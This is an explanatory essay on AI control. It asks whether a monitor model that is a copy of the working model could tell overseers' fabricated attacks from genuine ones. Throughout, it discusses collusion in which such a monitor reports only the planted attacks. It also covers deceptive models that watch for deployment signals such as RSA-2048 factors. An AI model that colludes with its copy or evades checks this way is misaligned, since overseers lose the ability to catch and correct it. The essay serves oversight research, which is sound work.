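# Is spotting a fabricated attack easier than fabricating a convincing one?

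## What is the argument about, and what does each side claim?

In AI monitoring, one AI model (the monitor) reads what another (the working model) has done and reports anything suspicious. Companies now run models as agents that write code, run commands and handle files over long sessions. This produces far more activity than people can read, so models do most of the reading. A company's most capable monitor is often a copy of the working model. In March 2026 OpenAI reported, in *How we monitor internal coding agents*, that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its most powerful models, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor saw everything the agent had seen and done, and the more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

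A reader of that announcement worried that if the latest model checks itself and one day really starts to scheme, it would "just decide not to snitch". The OpenAI researcher who had shared the work agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but still thought the strongest models were the best monitors on balance. This was partly because most of the misbehaviour so far looked like an obsession with finishing the task. Older models also read every session as a further check.

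Overseers, the people responsible for the system, can also use fabricated attacks to keep such a monitor honest. They prepare a harmful-looking action and show it to the monitor as if the working model had done it. Because they know which actions they planted, they can catch the monitor if it fails to report one. If the monitor cannot tell planted actions from real ones, its safest course is to report every harmful action. Developers already use similar material for the simpler job of measuring how much a monitor catches. For example, Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes testing a Claude-based monitor on synthetic attacks and on a few real sessions that people had altered by hand.

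The scheme depends on the monitor being unable to tell fabricated attacks from genuine ones, which are harmful actions that the working model took of its own accord. A monitor that can tell them apart and wants to shield its copy can report all the fabricated attacks and ignore the genuine ones. The overseers can only score it on the cases where they know the answer, so they see a perfect record. They end up trusting the monitor more than they did before the check, which is arguably worse than not running one. The dispute here is about whether a model could do this, not whether it would want to.

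### Harm, staging and authorship

A monitor might have to judge whether the action in a suspicious record is harmful, whether somebody staged it, or who wrote the record. A model can be good at one of these judgements and poor at another.

Everyone wants the monitor to judge harm well, since that is its official job, but judging harm doesn't help it tell fabricated attacks from genuine ones, because both look harmful. Models nevertheless treat harm as a sign of staging. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real records and asked which was more realistic. It tended to pick ordinary coding sessions over chats in which real users had asked for something harmful. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. A monitor that relied only on harm as a sign of staging would suspect every attack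 of being staged, including genuine ones, so it would do no better than chance at telling the two apart.

A good measurement therefore has to ensure that harmful behaviour alone doesn't reveal which sessions are staged. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares staged sessions with 30 real ones, 10 of which are labelled as containing misaligned behaviour, so that misbehaviour "is not itself a tell". In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute draw a related distinction between suicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the environment. An outlandish request looks like a test even in real use, whereas inconsistent files on a simulated computer look wrong only in the simulation. They argue that if the same tasks come up in real use, they arouse suspicion there too,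 so the test still represents real use fairly. By the same reasoning, a clue helps a monitor spot fabricated attacks only if genuine attacks lack it.

Whether an attack is staged is also a separate question from who wrote it. If overseers ask the working model to write an attack for them, the attack is still staged even though the model wrote it. If they take a real session and change one command, nearly everything in the record is real, but the working model did not write the command that matters.

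Some evidence suggests that whether a session seems staged depends partly on which model produced it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge real sessions from each of the same six models. None of the sessions was a test, but which model had produced a session accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the judges found it. Every judge rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. Self-recognition explains little of this, since on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more test-like, judges gave sessions from their own model family an average of 0.498 and those from other families 0.521.

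Kissane and colleagues tested a worry closer to the present one, that a judge model might label a scene as staged because it shows an action the model itself would never take. They ran ten staged sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model under test and ten with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3.2, then had both models judge all twenty. Which model had been under test made no notable difference to the judgments. The experiment covered only one scenario and twenty sessions, and judging whether a scene is staged is a different task from monitoring for the work of one's own copy.

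### The argument in five premises

The case against fabricated attacks runs as follows.

1. Genuine attacks come from the monitor's own copy.
2. The monitor can tell what its copy would and would not write.
3. Fabricated attacks come from another source or process.
4. The difference leaves marks that the monitor can read.
5. Overseers cannot remove those marks as easily as the monitor reads them.

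If all five hold, the monitor can tell fabricated attacks from genuine ones and keep doing so as the overseers improve their work.

Premise 1 is true because of the overseers' choice of monitor. They can make it false by using a different model, but then they may have to settle for a weaker one. Premise 2 is a claim about self-knowledge. The monitor has no memory of what its copy did, so it would have to rely on a sense of its own habits: how it phrases things, which tools it tends to use, and which harms it would think worth the risk. The last may be the hardest for anyone else to imitate, because overseers can only guess at what a scheming model would want.

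The words "or process" in premise 3 matter because a model that writes an attack on request may write differently from the same model acting on its own initiative. Premise 4 is needed because text from different origins can still look the same. A one-line command that deletes a folder reads the same whoever typed it, but a session of several hundred steps leaves far more room for something to look wrong.

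Premises 1 and 2 are needed only for the authorship route, in which the monitor fails to recognise its copy's writing. A monitor could also look for signs of staging, such as tool results that another model made up, and that route requires only the last three premises. So an experiment showing that models are bad at recognising their own writing would weaken the argument but not refute it.

Both routes need premise 5, because without it the marks are a temporary problem that overseers can fix with more effort. The intuition for the premise is that a fabricator has to get every detail right, while a discriminator (whoever is trying to tell fake from real) needs to catch only one mistake. The intuition against it is that overseers can discard poor fakes before the monitor sees them and have many real sessions to copy from, while the monitor may never learn whether its guesses were right.

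### The two replies

One reply, which attacks premise 3, is to have the suspect model write the fakes. If another instance of the working model composes the attack, the monitor can no longer spot the fake by its sense of what its copy would write, because its copy did write it. The difference in process remains, however, and the overseers would be relying on the model they suspect to help build the test meant to catch it, a job it might do badly on purpose.

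A version of this reply is already in use for staged tests. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) have an instance of the model under test criticise each move in the staged session and then choose the version that looks most like real use. They acknowledge that this "opens an extra surface for collusion", which they did not explore, though they saw no sign of the model reasoning about collusion.

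The other reply, aimed at premise 5, is to use a red team (a group of people or models who play the attacker) that is as capable as the suspect. Supporters of this reply accept that the fakes come from somewhere else and that first drafts will carry marks, but they argue that a fabricator as capable as the monitor can find and remove any mark the monitor would find.

The weak point is the step from finding a fake's flaws to removing them. A proofreader can notice that a line of dialogue sounds false without being able to write a convincing one. If spotting fakes is easier than making them at every level of ability, a red team that only equals the suspect model will lose, so the overseers need a stronger one. When the suspect is the best model anybody has, no stronger one is available. If the gap is small or absent, equal ability may be enough.

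A copy of the suspect is also a red team of equal ability, so overseers can make both replies with a single model. The first reply requires a copy, however, so a rival company's model of the same strength would support only the second.

### How researchers measure the ability to tell

A monitor reads a transcript, the record of a model's conversation or working session, including its tool calls and their results. Much of the evidence on whether models can recognise staged transcripts comes from audits, staged sessions in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and the environment to test another, the target. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for a widely used auditing tool, describes the process. A person supplies a short description of a scenario, which the auditor uses to invent a user, draft the target's standing instructions, carry on the conversation and simulate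 the tools. A judge model then scores the transcript.

In an audit, unlike in a fabricated attack, the target chooses its own actions and only its surroundings are false. But a judge that reads the finished transcript to decide whether it was staged is in much the same position as a monitor. Li and colleagues found that all twelve models they tried did this well above chance.

They report their results as AUROC, the chance that a discriminator rates a randomly chosen fake as more fake than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a judge scores six transcripts from 0 to 10 for how staged they look. Three fabricated ones get 9, 7 and 4, and three genuine ones get 6, 3 and 2. There are nine pairs of one fabricated and one genuine transcript, and the fabricated one scores higher in all but the 4 against the 6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about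 0.89. A tied pair would count as half.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that shows how many false alarms a judge must accept to catch a given share of the fakes. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained to radiologists why the area under that curve equals the share of correctly ranked pairs. In its example, one reader rated 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans on a five-point scale. Pairing each normal scan with each abnormal one gives 2,958 pairs, and the area was 0.893.

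Studies of audits more often use the realism win rate: how often a judge shown one staged and one real transcript takes the staged one for the real one. Here 50% means that the judge cannot tell. If the judge in the example simply went by its scores, the staged transcript would fool it in one pair out of nine, a win rate of about 11%. For a judge that scores each item separately, then,

realism win rate = 1 − AUROC.

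Hanley and McNeil also treated separate ratings as a stand-in for how the same reader would have judged the two images side by side. Psychologists still rely on that equivalence for human observers; *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided*, a 2025 vision experiment, adopts it "for reasonable assumptions". Language models do not seem to meet those assumptions. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon had two Claude models score ten staged and ten real transcripts one at a time. No staged transcript outscored a real one, which predicts a 0% win rate for staged transcripts in paired comparisons. When the same models saw the transcripts in pairs, the staged ones won 28 to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 4.4 to 7% with Opus 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5, a staged transcript's win rate was also 30 to 43 percentage points higher when it came second. A monitor that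 reads one session at a time is probably closer to separate scoring, in which case paired win rates would overstate how convincing fakes are. Menon leaves open which setting better reflects the awareness that matters.

Both measures also depend on which real transcripts the judge sees. Kissane and colleagues began with one researcher's everyday coding sessions, then added a mixed set that included harmful and unusual chats, because a judge could identify fakes in the everyday set just by picking the higher-stakes transcript. The right comparison for fabricated attacks would be attacks that the working model had made of its own accord, but those are scarce. As of March 2026, OpenAI had found agents working around restrictions in its monitoring, but no sabotage or scheming, so researchers mostly have to use milder kinds of real misbehaviour.

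## Is checking something generally easier than producing it?

Premise 5 is appealing largely because people often find that a solution is easy to check and hard to find. Factorisation is the standard example. To split 8,633 into two primes by trial, a person divides by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and succeeds at the 24th prime, 89. Someone who already has 89 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. As the numbers grow, multiplying stays quick, but searching for the factors takes an enormous amount of computation. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit challenge number. Weis found them in September 2026 with Anthropic's Claude, and any laptop can multiply them in well under a second.

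If fabricated attacks were like this, the monitor would have the multiplication and the overseers would have the search.

### A trigger that trainers cannot build

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes a case in which the people testing a model fail because of the asymmetry. In adversarial training, an adversary (usually another model) searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that trainers can penalise the misbehaviour. A deceptive model behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal once it is in use, which gives it a reason to look for signs that training is over.

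In an example Hubinger credits to Paul Christiano, a model behaves perfectly unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes published as a factoring challenge. The model can check for the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary cannot build such an input without factoring the number. Somebody will probably publish the factors one day, and the model will then encounter them in use. More generally, the model reacts to a property that is easier to check for in an input than to build into one. For a monitor, that property would be one that genuine attacks have and fabricated ones lack.

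Nobody has publicly factored RSA-2048. In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had broken it. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported that the agency was reviewing the claim, that no company had made it publicly and that experts were sceptical. Two days later the NSA and two other US agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but did not name RSA-2048. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) lists RSA-896 as the public factoring record and estimates that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work by the same method.

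Such a trigger depends on information that trainers don't yet have, so it can expire when that information becomes public. RSA-896 is also an example of this. Until September, trainers could not have tested a model that reacted only to the factors of that number. Now they can copy the factors from a web page.

In Hubinger's other example, a model trained on web text could treat anything dated after a certain year as a sign that training has ended. Trainers could fool a model that reads only the date stamp by typing a false date. Fooling a model that looks for unfamiliar news would be harder, because they would have to invent events and keep them consistent.

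Christiano's remedy is to have the adversary describe an input, in what he calls a pseudo-input, instead of producing one. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without factoring the number. The overseers then estimate how the model would behave on an input that fits the description. Christiano sets two conditions. It must still be feasible for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find one that exposes bad behaviour if any exists. The first condition excludes descriptions that have the bad behaviour built in, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", since no model could pass those.

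The hard part is then predicting what the model would do, since nobody can run it on an input that nobody can build. Hubinger expects success to depend heavily on tools for seeing inside the model. He finds some hope in using a strengthened version of the model as the overseer, which should know every test the model knows. For a monitor, a pseudo-input might be "a genuine attack by your copy". Overseers who studied the monitor's internals with that description in mind might find that it would stay silent. This description could not replace fabricated attacks as a deterrent, though, because overseers cannot slip it into the work that the monitor reads.

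Hubinger adds that a model that can't tell training from use may still misbehave occasionally at random, on the chance that it does so when it matters. This is less of a concern for a monitor that can't tell fabricated attacks from real ones. If it stayed silent at random, it would miss both kinds equally often, and the overseers would see the missed fabrications in its score.

### When many answers will do

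A factoring problem has one right answer and a test that everyone knows. When a problem has more right answers, the gap in difficulty between producing and checking can shrink or even reverse. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines this by comparing three tasks. Generation means producing a correct answer. Verification means judging whether a given answer is correct. Discrimination, in the paper's narrow sense, means picking the correct answer from a list that contains exactly one.

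Discrimination is easier than verification, because anyone who can verify can also discriminate by checking each option and choosing the one that passes. But someone who can pick the best of four options may be unable to tell whether a single answer is right. A monitor usually has to verify, since it sees sessions one at a time. This ranking applies to ideal solvers, and real models can depart from it. The Claude judges in Menon's experiment did worse with pairs of transcripts than with single ones.

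Where a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can generate it can also verify, by comparing a given answer with their own. Someone who can only verify may have to try candidates one after another. If |S| is the number of possible answers and |A| the number of correct ones, guessing at random takes on average

expected tries = |S| / |A|.

Guessing a ten-digit code at random takes ten billion tries on average if only one code opens the lock, but ten if a tenth of all codes do. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit, though its exact edge may be hard to draw.

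Producing something can even be easier than checking it. Suppose the task is to draw two networks of dots and lines that differ in structure, so that no rearrangement of the dots would make them match. Anyone can do this by giving one network four lines and the other five. Checking an arbitrary pair can be much harder, because two large networks may agree on every quick count and still differ. The paper calls this check NP-hard, which would put it among the hardest problems of its kind, but nobody has shown that it is. Having many right answers does not always make checking harder than producing. Half of all whole numbers are odd, and the last digit is enough to check any of them.

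### Dartboard or hidden key?

Overseers can use any fabricated session that the monitor would take for genuine, whereas RSA-2048 has only one correct factorization. They can also write many drafts and keep the best.

The longer a session is, the less likely a draft of it is to get past the monitor. Suppose that each step has a 99% chance of passing, independently of the others. A 300-step session then passes about 5% of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05, and overseers need about 20 complete drafts for each success. They can avoid most of that work by redrafting each faulty step as they go, which takes about 303 drafted steps in total, against about 6,000 for 20 full sessions. Ahlqvist and colleagues use this step-by-step selection for staged tests. Real sessions are harder to fix this way, because some faults are contradictions between distant steps and fixing one step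 can create a new fault elsewhere.

The calculation also assumes that overseers can tell which drafts would pass. Anyone can check a proposed factorization of RSA-2048, even though nobody can produce one, but a monitor's test might be private. If the monitor relies on some habit of its copy that the overseers have never noticed, they may write a passing draft by luck but be unable to tell it from the rest, so writing more drafts does little good. The habit might be easy to imitate once somebody found it. In that case the test is hard to pass because the overseers don't know about the habit, not because imitating it takes much work.

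The hidden-key case depends on premise 2, that the monitor can tell what its copy would write, because the monitor has to know the key too. If the monitor instead looks for ordinary signs of staging, overseers can at least try to run the same test themselves.

Overseers should still not assume that they will find every such sign. The wrong options in a multiple-choice test are a kind of fake, because somebody has to make them look as plausible as the right answer. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, it scored 39%, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, including extra wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 41%, where guessing gives 10%. Other researchers had built a test called GoldenSwag to reduce such shortcuts,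 but the model scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original version.

So a small discriminator found marks that a stronger fabricator had left, even where people had tried to remove them. This is some of the best support for premises 4 and 5 from outside AI monitoring. But the discriminator was trained on labeled examples, which a monitor may never get. When the researchers asked the same model to choose without that training, its score on MMLU-Pro fell to 23%.

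### How language models compare at the two jobs

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model recognises a good answer and how well it produces one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three such gaps. The computational gap appears in factoring, the factual gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list, and the aesthetic gap is the difference between admiring great prose and being able to write it. The study is about facts, but making a session look real seems closest to the aesthetic gap, which is the hardest to measure objectively.

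The researchers invented 150 facts, such as which imaginary drug cures which imaginary disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. After each pass through the material, they asked the models both to supply answers and to judge proposed ones. All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. Later training on unrelated facts also harmed their ability to produce the facts more than their ability to recognise them. With enough training, the gap between the two abilities usually closed, though it persisted throughout in one of the smallest models.

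After the researchers trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. A fabricator could benefit from this weakness, since a checker that accepts too much lets fakes through.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. GPT 5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, but when asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of true ones and rejected 88% of false ones. Across different subjects and years, Davidson and colleagues found that models could neither produce nor check answers about subjects with little coverage, and could do both when coverage was extensive. Models were better at checking than producing only for subjects in between. Letting them reason for longer did not close this gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to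 accept both true and false statements.

If this carries over to monitoring, a monitor's performance depends heavily on what it has learned about its copy's attacks. Models have seen many ordinary coding sessions but may have seen almost no genuine attacks by their own copies. That would put them in the range where a model can neither produce a genuine attack nor recognise one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models were better at judging whether each item fitted a rule than at listing all the items that did, and that this gap persisted in larger models. They showed models 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked them either to judge each word separately or to list all the words that fitted. They scored both tasks by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with wrong inclusions as well as omissions. In the Qwen2.5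 family, the judging score rose from 0.60 for the 3-billion-parameter model to 0.77 for the 72-billion one, while the listing score rose from 0.26 to 0.48, so the gap narrowed from 0.34 to 0.29.

There was a similar difference in programming. The Qwen models judged whether code was correct with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90, but only 19 to 42% of the correct solutions passed the tests the models wrote for the same tasks. Most of the faulty tests ran properly but checked for the wrong result.

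These gaps depended on how the researchers posed the task. Models that wrote the word rule as a short program, instead of listing the words, scored about 0.99. Turning on reasoning cut GPT-5.1's gap on the word lists from 0.26 to 0.01. Reasoning was less reliable for writing tests. It cut the gap for Anthropic's Opus from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not help GPT-5.1. Listing words is also harder than fabrication in one respect, because the list has to include every word that fits, while a fabricator needs only one good fake at a time.

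Chen and colleagues also found that when they planted errors in answer lists, models caught wrong entries far more often than missing ones. After allowing for false alarms, the detection rate was 0.30 for wrong entries and 0.09 for missing ones, and the second rate was within the margin of error of zero. A monitor may similarly be better at spotting a false detail than at noticing that one of its copy's habits is missing.

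*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) seemed to point the other way, and Chen and colleagues cite it as establishing that models can generate what they cannot discriminate. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. On ten sets, at least one of the models was better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a list. Both models showed this pattern on seven.

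The paradox is that models choose worse than people who write equally well. This can be true even of a model that chooses better than it writes. That was the result for images, where the image generator was less accurate than the models choosing between images. The language models in the study are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current monitors.

A more lasting result from West and colleagues is that accuracy depended heavily on how difficult the wrong options were. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were off the subject, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about facts, noting that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Overseers who measure a generation-verification gap with poor fakes therefore learn little about how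 well good fakes would do.

How hard checking is also depends on the form of the question. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro and a set of mathematics problems. Picking an answer from a list was much easier than producing one. Judging each option separately was about as hard as producing an answer, and smaller models were worse at it. Part of that difficulty came from strict scoring, since a model had to be right about every option to get credit. With ten options, a model that was right 95% of the time on each would pass only about 60% of the questions if its errors were independent. Still, much of the advantage of checking seems to come from seeing the right answer next to wrong ones, which a monitor reading one session cannot do.

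### Does a general law support premise 5?

No general result shows that spotting a fake is easier than making one. The firm results show that checking is easier when few answers are acceptable, but that producing can be easier when many are. In experiments, the checker had an advantage on most of the tasks tried, but its size varied with the material, the quality of the wrong answers and the way the question was put. It is reasonable to expect an equally able monitor to recognise an overseer's first drafts as fake, but the experiments give much less reason to expect this for drafts that the overseer has tested and revised.

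The size of the checker's advantage matters more than whether it exists. Under Premise 5, overseers cannot remove the marks as easily as the monitor reads them. Even if that is true, it may not hinder the overseers much, because they can spend days on a session that the monitor reads in a minute. They could produce a good fake if it took 20 drafts, but not if it took 35 billion times the largest public effort so far, as factoring RSA-2048 would. To conclude that fabricated attacks will fail because checking is easier, someone would have to show that realism takes an infeasible amount of work, or that the monitor uses a test the overseers cannot discover.

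## When is a fake impossible to tell from the real thing?

Overseers cannot list every test a monitor might use, but they can use probability theory to reason about all possible tests at once. They can treat genuine and fabricated attacks as samples from two probability distributions and ask how much the distributions overlap.

Let p(x) be the probability that a genuine attack produces session x, and q(x) the probability that the overseers' process produces the same session. If p and q are equal for every session, nobody can do better than guess whether a session is real or fake. Each session must therefore be as common among the fakes as among the real attacks, but a fake doesn't have to match any particular genuine attack.

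### The distance between two distributions

The standard measure of the difference is total variation distance, or TV. Take any yes-or-no test and compare how often genuine and fabricated sessions pass it. TV is the largest gap that any test could produce. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, give it in symbols as

TV(p, q) = max over E of [p(E) − q(E)] = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

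where E is any set of sessions and the sum runs over every possible session. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives another equivalent definition. Suppose somebody draws genuine and fabricated sessions in pairs and arranges for the two to be identical as often as possible. TV is the share of pairs that still differ.

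As an example, suppose that sessions differ only in how the working model ends them.

| Ending | Genuine, p | Fabricated, q | Gap | p/(p+q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Short summary | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Long summary | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The gaps add up to 0.2, so TV is 0.1.

### The best possible discriminator

The last column shows the best available estimate of the chance that a session is genuine, if the monitor sees equal numbers of both kinds. Out of many sessions with a long summary, 0.2 parts are genuine for every 0.3 parts fabricated, so two in five are genuine. In general the best discriminator is

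D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) derived this from a scoring rule. A discriminator that gives session x a probability D of being genuine scores log D if the session is genuine and log(1 − D) if it is fake. Session x therefore contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to the total. Its slope with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when D = p/(p + q).

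Only the ratio of p to q matters in this formula. A very strange session is no evidence of staging if such sessions are as rare among staged attacks as among genuine ones. A discriminator that uses the formula and picks the more likely source is right with probability ½ + TV/2, which is 55% in the example.

Goodfellow and colleagues needed the formula to analyse generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into fakes, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is real. The researchers compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. In each round, they first adjust the discriminator to separate real pictures from fakes, then adjust the generator to make the discriminator err more. If both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator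 reaches its best in every round, the generator eventually reproduces the real distribution exactly, and the discriminator outputs ½ for every picture.

In the ideal contest, the generator learns to make fakes that the discriminator can't tell from real examples. Overseers can't count on matching this, because the generator has a large collection of real examples and learns from the discriminator's exact reaction to each fake. A monitor that wants to protect its copy has no reason to share its suspicions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that even in ordinary GANs, training restricts both players to finite networks and small batches of data.

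Goodfellow and colleagues also describe two practical problems that overseers might recognise. Early in training, the fakes are so bad that the discriminator rejects them all with near certainty, which gives the generator little information about how to improve. Later, the generator may settle on a few outputs that fool the discriminator and lose the variety of the real data. Fabricated attacks built from one template would have the same flaw. Each might look plausible alone, but the template would appear far more often among the fakes than among genuine attacks.

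### A ceiling on AUROC

Researchers who study the detection of machine-written text have worked out what TV implies for AUROC. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any discriminator

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

The proof compares a discriminator's hit rate, the share of fakes it flags, with its false-alarm rate, the share of genuine items it flags. By the definition of TV, the hit rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. The curve behind AUROC plots hit rate against false-alarm rate, so it can't rise above a line that starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees and levels off at 1. This line cuts a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV from the top-left corner of the unit square. The area under the curve is therefore at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which expands to the bound.

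The ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595 for a TV of 0.1 and 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 for a TV of 0.2. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. The best discriminator doesn't always reach the ceiling. In the example with summaries it scores 0.565. It would reach 0.595 if a tenth of the fakes had a feature that never occurs in genuine attacks, a tenth of the genuine attacks had a feature that never occurs in fakes, and the rest were identical. The best discriminator's AUROC is never below ½ + TV/2, so for a TV of 0.1 it is between 0.55 and 0.595.

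The step in the middle of the proof is directly useful to overseers. Applied to a monitor's decision to stay silent, it becomes

silence on genuine attacks ≤ silence on fabricated attacks + TV.

Suppose a monitor fails to report 1% of fabricated attacks, and the total variation (TV) distance between fabricated and genuine attacks is 0.1. Then it fails to report at most 11% of genuine attacks, whatever its motives or abilities. Whether 11% is acceptable depends on how common attacks are and how much damage each does. Overseers can measure how often the monitor fails to report fabricated attacks, so the reliability of this bound depends on how well they know the TV distance.

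That knowledge is hard to get. If overseers try their own discriminators and the best one separates the two kinds by a margin of 0.05, they know only that TV is at least 0.05, because a better discriminator might separate them by more. Price and colleagues cite a result showing that even checking whether two distributions over strings of n binary digits are the same can take about 2^(n/2) independent samples. For strings of 100 digits, that is roughly a million billion samples, and an agent's session is much longer than 100 digits.

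### Many samples from one source

A small total variation distance (TV) between real and fake items protects a faker less when a discriminator can examine many items that all come from one source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of deciding whether a person or a program runs a Twitter account. One post may reveal little, but the discriminator can examine many posts from the same account.

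Suppose a mark appears in 55% of fabricated sessions and 45% of genuine ones, so TV is 0.1. Someone who sees one session and goes by the mark is right 55% of the time. Someone who sees 100 independent sessions, and knows they are either all fabricated or all genuine, can guess "fabricated" if more than half have the mark and be right about 84% of the time. With 400 sessions, accuracy rises to about 98%.

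Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed for a given AUROC in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC)),

so halving TV makes the job four times as long. This fits marks that both sources show at slightly different rates, but a mark that only fakes show takes far fewer samples. If 10% of fakes contain an impossible detail and no genuine session does, TV is again 0.1, but 16 sessions are enough to be right 90% of the time. With the 55% mark it takes about 160. Overseers should therefore worry more about occasional impossibilities than about slightly wrong frequencies.

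In one of the team's experiments, giving a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the detector's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, doubling the evidence would raise it only to about 0.81. Pairing the passages also changed the detector's training data, which may explain some of the difference.

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), which concerns tests for tampering with a deployed model, proves that N independent samples can separate two sources by a margin of at most N times the total variation distance (TV) between them. With a TV of 0.001, ten samples give a margin of at most 0.01. If TV is zero, no number of samples can distinguish the sources.

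A monitor gains less from repetition than the person studying a Twitter account does, because fabricated and genuine attacks arrive mixed together. It has to classify each session separately, and one fabricated attack is little evidence that the next is fabricated too. Overseers can also run the monitor without memory of earlier sessions.

But a long session contains many steps from the same source. If each of 300 steps has a TV of 0.001 given everything before it, the TV for the whole session can reach 0.3, which raises the maximum AUROC from about 0.501 to 0.755. Sadasivan and colleagues object to treating parts of one text as independent evidence, since sentences in a document are often correlated. An agent's actions are correlated too. If it writes one comment in an odd style, it will probably write the next the same way, so the second comment adds little evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues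 extended their result to dependent samples and found that detection remains possible but requires more samples.

### When the discriminator runs out of time

Total variation distance (TV) allows the discriminator any test, even one that would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Real monitors have limited time, which can help the fabricator enormously, as cryptographic pseudorandom generators show.

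Such a generator takes a short string of truly random digits, called the seed, and stretches it into a much longer string that looks random. With a seed of 128 binary digits and an output of 1,000, it can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible strings, so its output is almost completely different from true randomness, with a TV just below 1. A discriminator with unlimited time could try every seed and check whether any produces the string it was given. At a billion billion seeds per second, this would take about ten trillion years. Cryptographers believe that no efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, does noticeably better than guessing. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, and the belief that they do depends on the assumption that certain problems are hard.

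The generator may also be faster than the tests its output passes. *Pseudorandom Generators* notes that the discriminator may be any efficient procedure, even one more complex than the generator. *Lecture Notes on Pseudorandomness* explains that cryptography practically requires this, because an attacker will typically invest more effort than the legitimate users. This is a clear case of a fake that takes less work to make than to detect, the reverse of the RSA-2048 trigger.

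Complexity theorists also study generators that need more time than the tests they fool, so the fabricator succeeds but has to work harder than the discriminator. They use these generators to run a randomised algorithm without random numbers. They run the generator on every short seed, feed each output to the algorithm and take the majority answer. The algorithm is the test that the generator has to fool. Trying every seed is slow anyway, so a slow generator adds little to the total time.

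So computing limits don't favour either side in general. The outcome depends on what each side knows and how much time it has.

Language models generate text using pseudorandom numbers. Critics of the AUROC bound argued that this alone puts the TV between machine and human text close to 1, which would make the bound useless. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no efficient detector can exploit the difference without knowing the seed. They proved a version of the bound that uses the TV for the same model with truly random sampling, plus a negligible correction. For monitoring too, the relevant distance is the largest gap that any test the monitor can run would find, which may be much smaller than the true TV.

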